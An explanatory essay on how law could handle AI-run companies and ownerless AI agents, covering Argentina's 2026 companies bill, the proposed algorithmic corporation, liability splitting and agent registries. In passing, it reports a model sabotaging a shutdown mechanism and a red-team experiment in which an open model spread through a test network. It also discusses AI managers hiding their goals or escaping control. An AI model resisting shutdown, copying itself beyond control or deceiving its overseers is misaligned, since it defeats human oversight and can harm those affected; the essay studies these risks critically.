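Under Delaware's rule, a director can approve everything an AI agent proposes without reading it, so the rule does not ensure that a human makes the decisions. But she takes a personal risk by doing so, which gives her some reason to read the proposals.

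### What the Argentine bill would allow

President Javier Milei's government sent its bill to Congress on 29 May 2026. It would replace the 1972 companies law and give shareholders much more freedom to write their own rules, according to Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. Only a few of the more than 270 articles in the May text, the Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), concern AI.

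Article 14 covers a company of any type that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no human staff for its ordinary operations. The company must declare this in its articles of association and include the word "Automatizada" (Automated) in its name. It is liable with its own assets for harm its AI agents cause to others. The article does not mention carelessness, so a court could read it as imposing liability without fault.

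If Ana's bicycle company met this description, the mechanic could tell from its name that nobody worked there, but not whether it could pay him. Anyone could consult the company's file at the public registry for free, although the bill keeps accounts and other financial information out of that file. Ana might also avoid the label by hiring one person the business needed for its ordinary work.

Articles 258 to 265 create a separate type of company, the decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO. In a DAO, a set of technical rules called the protocol does some or all of the work of a board. For instance, members might vote with digital tokens, and the protocol might then release money automatically. A company that only uses software to keep its records does not qualify.

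A DAO must have at least one human legal representative, whose name goes in the public registry. The wording is looser for the simplified company, a flexible type of company whose rules also fill gaps in the rules on DAOs. One or more humans "may" legally represent it. That could mean only that shareholders can choose how many representatives to have, or it could allow a company with no human representative.

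The founders of a DAO must also identify its protocol in the registration documents and register any replacement within 30 days. Permanent loss of access to the protocol through no fault of the members is a ground for dissolving the DAO. Dissolution would end the company's legal existence but would not recover any cryptocurrency that only the lost protocol could release.

### Finding the owners

Under the bill, a DAO's protocol must ensure that only people or firms with verified identities can acquire or transfer a share, and it must link every share to its holder at all times. The registry can refuse or cancel the registration of a DAO that does not do this. If the protocol is not yet running when the DAO registers, the founders have six months to get the identity checks working. Removing the checks later is a ground for dissolution.

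A DAO's shareholder may itself be a company, so the shareholder's name doesn't always show who ultimately owns or controls the DAO. The DAO therefore needs a technical way to answer official requests for that information. If it has to register with Argentina's anti-money-laundering agency, one of its legal representatives must serve as compliance officer. Inspectors need a court order to examine parts of the protocol that are trade secrets.

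For companies in general, the bill bans hidden shareholders and people who lend their names to conceal the real owner. Both are liable without limit once the company's assets run out. This could matter a great deal for an automated company, because the person behind it may be the only one with money.

### Who would pay under the bill

The table covers the main parties in the May text.

| Party | What it could have to pay |
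|---|---|
| Automated company or DAO | Compensation for harm its systems cause, up to everything it owns |
| Ordinary shareholder | Nothing beyond the agreed investment, in most types of company |
| Legal representative of a simplified company or DAO | Compensation for harm from deliberate wrongdoing, abuse of powers, or a breach of the law, the articles or instructions |
| Promoter who sets up a DAO | The debts of setting it up, until the DAO registers and takes over the legitimate ones |
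| Hidden shareholder or front man | Whatever the company cannot pay |

Suppose a DAO has $10,000 and its protocol causes $300,000 of damage. If the representative followed instructions and broke no law, he would owe nothing. A claimant could argue that carelessness is itself a breach of the law, but the bill limits representatives' liability to a short list of wrongs that does not mention carelessness. A simplified company's articles can also waive some of the duties its administrators owe it.

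The claimant could also invoke article 3, which lets a judge disregard the company's separate personality if someone has used the company to break the law or frustrate other people's rights, even without proof that they meant to cheat anyone. The judge could then make the shareholders or controllers pay. But judges must use this power sparingly, and a decision to use it applies only to the case before them.

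The bill also prevents registries from adding their own conditions. If officials wanted automated companies to carry insurance, they would probably have to ask Congress to require it.

### Are human shareholders optional?

The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) describes Milei's pitch as a "non-human corporation" that signs contracts and holds assets on its own, with human shareholders optional. The May text supports only a narrow version of this. Under article 1, a company needs one or more persons who agree to invest in it and share its profits and losses. These persons can be other companies or associations, so a company could have no direct human shareholders. But the articles on automation and DAOs do not make an AI agent a person, so an agent could not be a shareholder.

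The Next Web goes further and describes AI agents owning a company with no shareholders, which is hard to reconcile with article 1. It also emphasises that a human promoter has unlimited liability for a DAO's debts at formation. That is accurate, but the liability covers only the costs of setting up the DAO. This is less than The Next Web implies, and it is little help to someone the DAO harms a year later. The bill still requires more human involvement than Milei's pitch suggests.

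### The debate in the Senate

Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, defended the bill before the Senate's General Legislation Committee on 24 June. He saw no reason to think that these companies would be less safe than others (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The objections concerned liability, state control, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). According to Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026), the most delicate legal problem was how to attribute and prove intent and responsibility when a business has no human operators.

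Milei argued on social media that a defined legal category would make AI-run businesses easier to regulate, because regulators would have a named entity to deal with. This is reasonable if the alternative is an AI agent trading with no company behind it, but weaker if the alternative is an ordinary company with a human director, since regulators can already deal with the company and its director.

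Milei was responding to critics of the bill, including the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had argued that removing a clearly accountable human would create the kind of liability gap that company law exists to prevent. Milei had compared his plan to the Dutch East India Company, and Harari pointed out that this company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire. Humans ran that company, so its history is a weak argument for human directors, though it is a good warning about powerful companies. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. The bill is compatible with that view because it gives legal standing to the company, not the agent.

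The committee resumed its debate on 11 August (Ybarra 2026, in *Senado*). La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026) reports that the specialists who testified that month disagreed about the bill. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that Patricia Bullrich, who leads the government's bloc in the Senate, then made a concession by announcing that automated companies would need a responsible party. She said the board would need at least one member competent to control the automated systems.

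It is unclear whether that member has to be human. Bullrich spoke of "responsables físicos", which suggests humans, but she also said that a legal person, such as a company, could fill the role. If a company is enough, Ana could set up a second one with $1,000 and appoint it to supervise the first. The amendment would protect victims much better if it required a human, or a firm with enough money or insurance to pay a likely claim.

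On 20 August the bill was still in committee, with several more weeks of debate to come. A separate bill in the lower house, the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, also covers automated companies and DAOs. Its title includes "human responsibility", and it provides for identifying companies' real owners.

### The algorithmic corporation

Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib begin with a different problem, how to identify which AI agent did something. In their example, set in 2030, a user lets Claude speed up a slow internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself and brings in AI models from other companies. Three months later, the FBI tells the user that their home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's. The records show that an agent calling itself Claude approved the connection, but nobody admits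 to running it, and some of the other agents no longer exist.

Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal person for such cases, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose their identities, which many American states do not require of the owners of limited liability companies. A sale of the A-corp would take effect only once it was publicly recorded.

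The A-corp would act through a digital certificate. The human owner gives an AI manager a secret key, much like the key to a cryptocurrency wallet. The manager can then issue limited permissions to other agents, such as permission to inspect network settings or to spend up to $100. Each agent uses its permission to sign the orders it places. The seller's software checks the signature against a public register and confirms that the order is within the limit. An action legally counts as the A-corp's only if it has a valid signature.

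A valid signature would bind the A-corp. An ordinary company can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee acted outside the job, but an A-corp could not, because the law would not recognise the individual agent at all. For the same reason, a hacker who stole the key would also bind the A-corp. The hacker's victims would not have to prove that the A-corp's security was poor, as they would under the law of negligence.

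The certificate is more useful for contracts than for accidents. A bank can refuse an unsigned payment, but a badly protected router or water valve will respond to any agent that has the password. The scholars recognise that a pedestrian or a neighbour cannot check a certificate before an accident. They would eventually require AI agents that take significant public actions to work through a registered A-corp, and require businesses to verify them. This should reduce the number of unregistered agents, but someone harmed by one would still have to find out who ran it.

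### Thin and thick identity

The proposal distinguishes two ways of identifying an AI agent. One, thin identity, ties the agent's act to a human. If a signed order came from an A-corp that Ana owns, the register identifies her as the owner, and a court can ask whether she did anything wrong.

Thick identity picks out the agent itself, a set of AI systems that act together over time toward reasonably stable goals. Arbel and colleagues think the law also needs this kind of identity, because an owner cannot foresee or watch everything an AI agent does. They compare this with a murder by a Walmart employee. Holding Walmart liable may sometimes make sense, but a law that could never punish the employee would miss the person best placed to prevent the crime.

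Punishment works only if it reaches the right target. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whenever either of them misbehaves. If Betty does not care what happens to Anna, she has no reason to behave, and the law should treat the twins as two agents. If the twins care only that one of them succeeds, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes so that Betty can continue, and the law should treat them as one.

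It is hard to know which situation applies to AI systems. Seventeen copies of Claude might share one goal, or each might pursue only the task in its own instructions. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Telling models that the computer held their only copy increased resistance among those that already resisted. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models treat copies of themselves as a form of survival. That is possible, but a small change in wording can alter a model's behaviour for other reasons, so the experiment is weak evidence about what a model counts as itself.

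The A-corp makes it unnecessary to settle this in advance. The law would treat the A-corp as the agent, and its managers would have to work out for themselves which other AI systems they could trust.

### Why scarce money might make AI managers careful

An AI agent needs computing power to pursue any goal, and usually needs money to pay for it. If an A-corp harms someone, a court can take its money, which leaves its managers less able to pursue their goals. This can influence them even if they do not fear punishment or care about the law, as long as they recognise that they will achieve less without the money.

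The same reasoning should make them careful about sharing control. Suppose one copy of Claude holds an A-corp's key and has been told to book a flight to Istanbul. Another copy, told to book a flight to Copenhagen, offers to help. If the first copy gives the second full access, the second may spend the money on the wrong flight. The first copy would be safer letting the second research taxis to the airport, and extending its permissions only if it proves reliable.

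Some managers will misjudge this, and Arbel and colleagues expect those managers' A-corps to waste money, run out of computing power and disappear. They expect A-corps whose managers pursue compatible goals to survive. Over time, each surviving A-corp should behave like a single agent with stable goals. Competition is supposed to weed out badly run companies in this way, but a failing A-corp may harm many people before it disappears.

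The argument also depends on the A-corp having something substantial to lose. Suppose an AI manager could gain $50,000 for its project through fraud, with a one in ten chance that a court discovers it. If the A-corp has $10,000 and the court would take all of it along with the proceeds, the expected gain is $45,000 and the expected loss is $1,000. If the A-corp has $1 million to lose, the expected loss is $100,000, which is more than the expected gain. The A-corp could also lose future earnings, but these may be small for a new A-corp with few customers.

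### The case for limited liability

Arbel and colleagues would nevertheless start with limited liability for the human owners. They argue that owners would still risk whatever they had invested, and that existing doctrines could reach the rest of their money in the worst cases, such as when an owner deliberately told the A-corp to do wrong, mixed its money with his own or gave it far too little capital. Anyone who negligently built a dangerous AI system would also remain liable. They think that making an owner pay for harm no human could practicably have prevented would be unfair and would not deter anything.

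Their other reason for limited liability is that it would encourage people to register their AI agents instead of running them anonymously. They are willing to change the rule if it works badly, and would consider unlimited liability as a last resort.

The deterrence argument is incomplete because, as with strict liability, an owner who has to pay for unavoidable accidents may decide not to use the agent. The practical argument is stronger, at least until registration becomes compulsory. After that, owners would have to register anyway, and legislators could demand more capital or insurance in return for limited liability.

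### One company or a hundred

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank examines when limited liability for AI entities would still encourage enough care (paper abstract in Solum's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026). He is first concerned that such entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide a business among many of them.

Suppose an owner has 100 AI agents and $1 million of capital, and one agent causes a $500,000 loss. The table shows what the victim can recover if the claim is valid and, except in the last row, only the company that ran the agent is liable.

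| Structure | Capital in each company | Victim receives | Victim loses | Capital the owner's companies keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company with 100 agents | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | None | $500,000 |
| 20 companies with five agents each | $50,000 | $50,000 | $450,000 | $950,000 |
| 100 companies with one agent each | $10,000 | $10,000 | $490,000 | $990,000 |
| 100 companies, all liable together | $10,000 | $500,000 | None | $500,000 |

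Every row has the same business and total capital. The second row illustrates Zucca's finding that even entities with a few units each keep most of the protection from liability, so banning companies with a single agent would not be enough.

Splitting also gives the owner less reason to be careful. Suppose each of the 100 agents has a one in 1,000 chance of causing such a loss in a given year. The expected harm is $50,000 a year, and a $10,000 test would halve it. A single company would buy the test, because it would save about $25,000. If the owner uses 100 companies, the companies can expect to pay out a total of only $1,000 a year, so the test would save $500 and the owner would not buy it.

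A capital requirement of $10,000 per company does not discourage splitting, since all 100 companies meet it. A requirement of $500,000 would, but it would also shut out a café owner who wants one AI agent to order coffee beans.

Arbel and colleagues doubt that A-corps would multiply in this way, because registering and funding each one costs money and because dealing through many companies is inconvenient. They note that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But AT&T, unlike an unknown operator, has a valuable name that it wants customers to recognise. Costs may also be low under Argentina's bill, which gives registries 24 hours to register a simplified company once the paperwork is in order and sets no minimum capital in its section on these companies.

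Taxi owners were splitting their businesses into separate companies long before AI. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York case that Arbel and colleagues cite, a taxi injured a pedestrian, who alleged that its owner had divided a fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and only the $10,000 of insurance that the law required. The court held that this was not enough to make the owner personally liable, and that requiring more insurance was up to legislators. A court could likewise refuse to look behind 100 A-corps to compensate a victim.

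Zucca would make companies under common control liable together, as in the last row of the table. The A-corp register would make this much easier, because it would show that one person owned all 100 companies. Owners could still put companies in the names of friends or relatives, but a rule like Argentina's ban on front men would help with that.

### When every copy fails at once

Joint liability works when one agent fails, but Zucca's next concern is that many entities use the same AI model. Suppose a faulty update makes each of the 100 agents cause a $500,000 loss in the same week. The claims come to $50 million, but the capital is still $1 million. Each victim gets $10,000, whether the owner has one company or a hundred, and the victims lose $49 million in total.

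The owner could not have repaired the model, so the developer's incentives matter most. Zucca compares the developer to a bank that makes loans and sells them to investors. A bank that keeps no share of the loans has little reason to check whether borrowers can repay, so financial rules require it to keep at least 5 per cent of the risk. The victims of a defective model are worse off than the investors, because the victims never agreed to take the risk and could not charge for it.

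Suppose that without more testing there is a one in five chance of the $49 million loss, and that $2 million of testing would prevent it. The expected loss is $9.8 million, so the testing is worth doing. But if the developer had to cover only 5 per cent of what the companies could not pay, its expected cost would be $490,000, and it would save money by skipping the tests. Zucca concludes that the developer should bear nearly all of the loss that deployers cannot pay. If nobody can observe how much safety work the developer does, it should bear the full harm from its defects.

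He also criticises capital rules that aim only to keep firms solvent. Insurance regulation requires firms to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, a 99.5 per cent standard. A shared failure with a one in 500 annual chance could fall outside that standard. The developer would then need the same capital whether or not it worked to prevent the failure, so the rule would not reward prevention.

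Zucca wants developers to be liable for harm from defects in their models and to hold capital to pay for it. This would be hard on a developer that gives its model away and has no fees from which to build up capital. But a free model running in thousands of companies could do as much harm as a paid one. Legislators who want to protect free models would have to find the money elsewhere, for instance from a fund that the companies using them pay into.

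### Deception and loss of human control

A more basic worry is that the A-corp lets AI agents control money and choose their own subordinates, and these agents might lie about who they are, hide their goals or escape human control.

Lies about identity are the easiest of these to deal with, because a forged certificate would fail the check against the public register. Arbel and colleagues would add penalties for presenting false credentials, and might make businesses that skip the check share liability. They accept that market pressure will not make everyone check, since some buyers and sellers, such as those trading in illegal goods, prefer anonymity.

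Hidden goals are harder to detect. An AI manager might behave well for years only because it does not yet have enough money to pursue its real goal. Arbel and colleagues answer that the law can respond to what the A-corp does without knowing its goals, and that its managers have their own reasons to monitor and audit one another. This should work for ordinary fraud, which a court can punish afterwards, but it is much less convincing if the first serious offence is a catastrophe. Taking an A-corp's $1 million does little for the victims of a billion-dollar disaster, and it will not deter an AI manager that expects to be beyond the reach of any court by then. Arbel and colleagues count both deceptive AI systems and catastrophic one-off harms among the important objections to their plan.

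They also consider an AI model that copies itself to a computer outside its developer's control. They compare the copy to DNA in a test tube because it can do nothing until somebody runs it. Running it takes computing power, and they expect sellers of computing power to prefer an A-corp as a customer because a seller can enforce a contract against it. A manager that gave its copy some of the A-corp's money would also have less for its own work.

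The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki would instead ban algorithms from running businesses, because he expects such businesses to be useful mainly for crime and to settle wherever the rules are weakest. Arbel and colleagues reply that large countries can make registration a condition of selling in their markets or buying computing power there. That would put strong pressure to register on any AI agent that needs a bank account or a long-term supplier, but less on one that pays for its servers in advance with cryptocurrency, because a seller who already has the money does not need an enforceable contract.

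## AI agents with no identifiable owner

An ownerless AI agent is one that keeps operating although no responsible human or firm exists or can be found. For example, an agent that pays for its servers out of its own earnings can keep running after the person who set it up has died. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) also lists cases where the operator has dissolved, has made itself anonymous or never existed as a legal person.

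### A business that outlives its owner

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, outline the case of an AI agent with no identifiable owner. Suppose that Ruth sets up an AI agent that translates product manuals for customers who pay in cryptocurrency. It earns $3,000 a month and spends $1,000 on servers. Ruth dies when its wallet holds $40,000. Nobody else knows about the agent, so it keeps running, and two years later the wallet holds $88,000. The agent then mistranslates the wiring instructions for an imported oven, and a fire at the bakery that ordered the translation does $120,000 of damage.

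The bakery cannot sue the agent. Leibo and colleagues explain that people normally blame the operator if a machine worked as designed and the manufacturer if it did not. Here the operator is dead, and the closest thing to a manufacturer may be a loose group of volunteers who wrote open-source code without knowing that anyone would use it to translate manuals.

Ruth's agent and the one in the paper are both invented, and Truth Terminal, AIXBT and Lobstar Wilde all had human keepers. But an ownerless agent might be hard to recognise, because a payment signed by a program looks the same on a public ledger as one signed by a person. An ownerless agent also need not be a scam. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI system that people have come to trust to settle a certain kind of dispute. It might do this well for years after its owner's death, until the system or the world around it changed.

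### Who inherits the wallet

In England and the United States, a dead person's property passes to her estate, and an executor or administrator collects it, pays her debts and distributes the rest. Ruth's $40,000 belongs to her estate even if her relatives have never heard of it. The $48,000 that the agent earned after her death probably does too, as would the coins in a vending machine that kept selling drinks after its owner died. If she left no will and no relatives close enough to inherit, the property goes to the Crown in England and to the state in the United States.

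A stranger who found the key could not keep the money by calling it abandoned. An owner abandons property only by meaning to give it up, and Ruth did not mean to. If a living owner had published a notice renouncing every claim to the wallet, the first person to take control of the coins might own them, but the agent could not.

American states also have unclaimed-property laws, which require banks and many other businesses to hand over a customer's money to the state after several years without contact. These laws could help if an exchange held Ruth's coins, although the agent's trading might make the account look active. If only the agent had the key, no business could hand the coins over.

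The bakery's claim against the estate is uncertain. Ruth cannot have agreed to a job that began two years after her death, and a human agent's authority normally ends when the principal dies. The bakery might do better to argue that she was careless while she was alive, because she built an agent that nobody else could stop. If a court agreed, the estate would owe $120,000 and could put the $88,000 towards it, provided somebody could move the coins.

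In English law, an executor who carries on a dead person's business is personally liable for the debts she incurs, with a right to reimbursement from the estate much like a trustee's. An executor who discovers the agent and lets it take new orders therefore risks becoming the responsible human it lacked, so a cautious executor would stop it.

### A temporary manager

A court can act before it knows who inherits. Courts can appoint a receiver to look after disputed property, as one did at Ayodhya in 1950. English and American courts can also appoint a temporary administrator to collect and preserve a dead person's property. Either appointment would cover Ruth's wallet and her contract with the server company, so the judge would not need to decide what kind of thing the agent is.

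If the only copy of the key is on the rented server, switching the server off could cut off access to all $88,000. The manager should therefore have the server company preserve a copy first, then move the money to a wallet she controls, and only then stop the agent from taking new orders. She could let it finish harmless jobs, refund the others and hold the remaining money for the bakery and Ruth's heirs.

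A gradual shutdown is even more useful if many people depend on the agent. Leibo and colleagues compare an AI system embedded in payments or a supply chain to a bank that is "too big to fail", because stopping it suddenly could do more damage than the original fault. They give this as a reason to make the agent a legal person, but a manager can wind down a business that isn't one, as insolvency practitioners regularly do.

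Someone has to apply for a manager to be appointed, and the manager has to be able to reach the agent's assets. The bakery has reason to apply because it has $88,000 at stake. But if the server is in a country whose courts will not help, and the company running it ignores foreign orders, the manager will have authority over the wallet but no way to open it.

### Owner or guardian

Legislators could require every AI agent to have a human or a company behind it. Leibo and colleagues distinguish two forms this requirement could take. An owner has rights over the agent and may sell, change or delete it. A guardian has duties towards the agent and must manage its affairs for its benefit, as the guardians of a child or the Whanganui River do.

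If Ruth owned the agent, she could spend the $40,000 on a holiday. If she were its guardian, spending the money that way would breach her duty, and she would need a good reason to switch the agent off. She would also have to work out what is good for a translation program, which is much harder than working that out for a polluted river.

Leibo and colleagues think neither arrangement is enough, because even a living owner or guardian may argue that she did not control or foresee what the agent did. This is less of a problem than they suggest. She can still be liable for her own carelessness, and in California she could not use the agent's autonomy as a defense.

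Their other objection is that both arrangements fail when the human is missing. They point out that societies that treated slaves as property still treated escaped slaves as quasi-persons to hold them responsible. They also compare an agent whose guardian has disappeared to an orphan, whose obligations somebody still has to deal with. They conclude that the law needs a default form of personhood for the AI system itself.

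The orphan is a poor example to support default personhood. When a child's guardian dies, a court appoints another one, and the child does not take on an adult's responsibilities. Similarly, an executor replaces a dead owner. A missing human is therefore a reason to look for a successor before changing the agent's status. The argument for default personhood is much stronger if "Ruth" was only ever a pseudonym, because no court could then tell whose estate the wallet belonged to.

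### Making the AI system answerable

Leibo and colleagues propose that legislators split up the bundle of rights and responsibilities that makes up personhood. They model the responsibilities on those of a ship, which a court can seize and sell when its owner is out of reach. For the rights, meaning what people owe to the entity, their model is the Whanganui River. In their example, a family has consulted an AI system trained on a late grandmother's diaries and messages for decades. The family might come to regard it as an ancestor and feel bound to look after it, whether or not it can suffer.

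A court would only need to treat Ruth's agent like a ship, which it could make pay without giving it a right to keep running. If an exchange held the agent's coins and obeyed the court, the bakery would recover the $88,000 and lose the other $32,000.

A claim against the wallet may not require personhood. American prosecutors already bring forfeiture cases in which the named defendant is a quantity of Bitcoin, without anyone treating the coins as a person. Legislators could let the bakery bring its claim on the same basis.

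Either way, somebody would have to speak for the defendant. A shipowner usually appears in court because he wants his ship back, and the Whanganui River has two people whose job is to act for it. But if a fraudster invented an $88,000 claim against Ruth's agent, nobody would appear to contest it. An ownerless agent would have the same problem as a plaintiff. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) imagines an AI agent suing a supplier that took its money and delivered nothing. If an ownerless agent had paid a year in advance for servers it never received, it might have an excellent case, but it would need a human to bring it. Even with default personhood, a judge would therefore still have to find a representative, ideally one with no claim on the agent's money.

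Leibo and colleagues would also have agents register before they could trade. A court could then seize an agent's registered title, meaning its right to operate in the economy. This might stop the next bad translation, but it would not compensate the bakery, because a revoked licence has no resale value. Their other suggestion therefore matters more, that institutions should ask whether an agent can pay for damage before giving it its own credential.

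They compare an agent that loses its title to a medieval outlaw, whom the courts no longer protected. Other agents would refuse to deal with it, and the rules could let them seize its assets without liability. That would be unfair to Ruth's heirs, who own those assets, and to the bakery, because a faster program might empty the wallet first.

### Returning under a new name

Unlike a person, who cannot easily change her face, her fingerprints and everyone who knows her, a program can copy itself and obtain new credentials within minutes. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a "phoenix company", which takes over a failed company's business and leaves its debts behind.

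One of the two defences they outline gives each agent a permanent identifier, requires a deposit that the agent forfeits for misconduct, and puts new agents from a sanctioned operator on probation. Like an A-corp's capital, the deposit must be large enough to outweigh what the agent could gain by misconduct.

The other defence identifies an agent by its relationships. An agent could trade only if a supervisor, an organisation and its peers accepted some responsibility for it, and they would be penalised too if it did harm. A copy of a sanctioned agent would then have to persuade others to take that risk. This defence handles copying better, but it would exclude Ruth's agent from the start because no living person supervises it.

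In both designs, the companies that train the underlying models would refuse to serve agents without valid credentials. These companies are few and easy to find. But an agent that runs an open-weight model on a rented server does not need their permission.

### Registration and expiring authority

Blycha and colleagues approach the problem from the other end, by trying to keep ownerless agents out of ordinary commerce. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture, or AULA, ties each agent to an identified legal person before it does any business. For Ruth's agent it would work roughly like this:

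1. Ruth registers the agent under her verified identity. The public entry does not name her, but the registrar knows who she is. A founding document records who created the agent, and another sets out what it may do. An agent with no identified person behind it cannot register.
2. A separate record-keeping service, which holds the full documents, issues the agent a signed credential that is valid for a limited time.
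3. Before each legally significant act, a checking program compares the act with Ruth's instructions. It can allow the act, block it, refer it to her or pass it to the record-keeping service.
4. When the agent offers to translate the oven manual, the bakery's software checks that the credential is genuine and in date, that it covers this kind of work and that the register shows no revocation. It can use a stored copy of the register's entry.

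The bakery and other customers do the most important checking, much as sellers would check an A-corp's certificate. The registrar also refuses to register more agents for anyone whose agents have lost their authority.

An agent's instructions can require it to report back at set intervals, and can automatically reduce or end its authority if it fails to. In an example from Blycha and colleagues, an agent must check in five times a day to ask how many cinema tickets to buy, and must buy none if nobody answers. Suppose that Ruth's agent has a 30-day credential, which she last renewed on 1 March, the day she died. When it expires on 31 March, the wallet holds about $42,000. Customers who check credentials then turn the agent away, and the bakery does not place its order two years later.

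An automatic reply from a server proves only that the agent can reach the server. If the record-keeping service also renewed the credential automatically, the agent could keep trading for decades after Ruth's death. The grounds for revocation include a change in legal status, which could cover a death, but someone would have to report the death. Renewal can detect an owner's death only if it requires fresh approval from a living person. Monthly approvals would be a nuisance, and an owner who spent six weeks in hospital might lose her business, so she would be wise to name a deputy.

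AULA would not transfer the $42,000 to anyone. But the registrar could disclose Ruth's identity where the law required it, and a court would then know to contact her executor.

### Unfinished contracts

An expired credential does not cancel existing contracts. Suppose a customer paid $500 on 20 March for a translation due on 10 April. The credential was still valid when the customer paid, and the customer had no way of knowing that Ruth was already dead.

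Apparent authority can continue after an agent's real authority has ended. Blycha and colleagues cite an 1879 English case in which a man's insanity ended his agent's authority, but the man was still bound to a trader who had no notice of the insanity. It is less certain that a court would apply this rule after the principal's death, and the court would also have to extend the rule to software.

A standing contract between the two sides can settle much of this in advance. It can set notice periods, compensation and what happens if the agent fails, and provide that a recorded revocation counts as notice to the customer. Without such terms, a sudden lapse in the agent's authority might cause harm, because software that rejects everything from the agent will also reject the finished translation. Where a complete stop would be harmful, Blycha and colleagues suggest narrowing the agent's authority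 instead. Ruth's agent could then deliver the jobs it had accepted but take no new ones. If it could not finish them, the customer would have to ask the estate for a refund, and the executor would need the key to pay it.

### Trading outside the register

AULA deals fairly well with copies made by registered agents. Each copy needs its own entry, linked to its parent's, and cannot have wider authority than its parent. Revoking the parent's credential also invalidates its copies' credentials. A copy that returns under a new name needs a new human to register it. The registrar would refuse Ruth if she had lost her registration, but she could pay a stranger for the use of their name. Leibo and colleagues worry about such a market, in which poor people sell their identities to AI systems.

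The register can do much less about an agent that never applies. Blycha and colleagues accept that if someone runs an unregistered copy of an open-weight model on hardware outside the scheme, only participants' refusal to deal with it will constrain it. An agent that takes over other people's computers does not need a server company to accept its credential. Blycha and colleagues cite an experiment by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team in which an openly available model spread to all eight machines in a test network in four out of five trials. The researchers had made breaking in trivially easy, so the result is weak evidence about well-defended networks. Each generation left notes for the next, and the success rate for setting up the model on new hardware rose from 45 per cent to between 61 and 84 per cent.

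Ruth's agent is more law-abiding and has to buy its computing. It needs only one server company that takes cryptocurrency and doesn't ask who is buying, and public blockchains will process any payment with a valid signature. The agent is more likely to have trouble getting customers. Blycha and colleagues report that banks have begun to block outside AI agents from customer accounts, and a business with an insurer and an auditor would have good reason to require a credential.

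The refusals would have to be very widespread to shut the agent down. If two-thirds of its customers turned it away, it would still earn $1,000 a month, exactly enough to pay for its servers. If all of them did, the $40,000 it had when Ruth died would keep it running for 40 months. A translation agent without customers could do little harm, but a different program with money and nothing to sell might still trade on a cryptocurrency exchange that did not check.

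No such register exists yet. According to Blycha and colleagues, no national digital identity scheme in force covers AI agents, although Estonia is testing identity codes for them and a draft law in Vietnam would link software to the identity of its owner. AULA's simulation tests were still running when they published the paper in November 2026. They want the registry to be independent of every AI company, but Nooriam, the firm that developed AULA's protocols, maintains them for now. They suggest an independent standards body could take over, which would be sensible before any government made registration compulsory.
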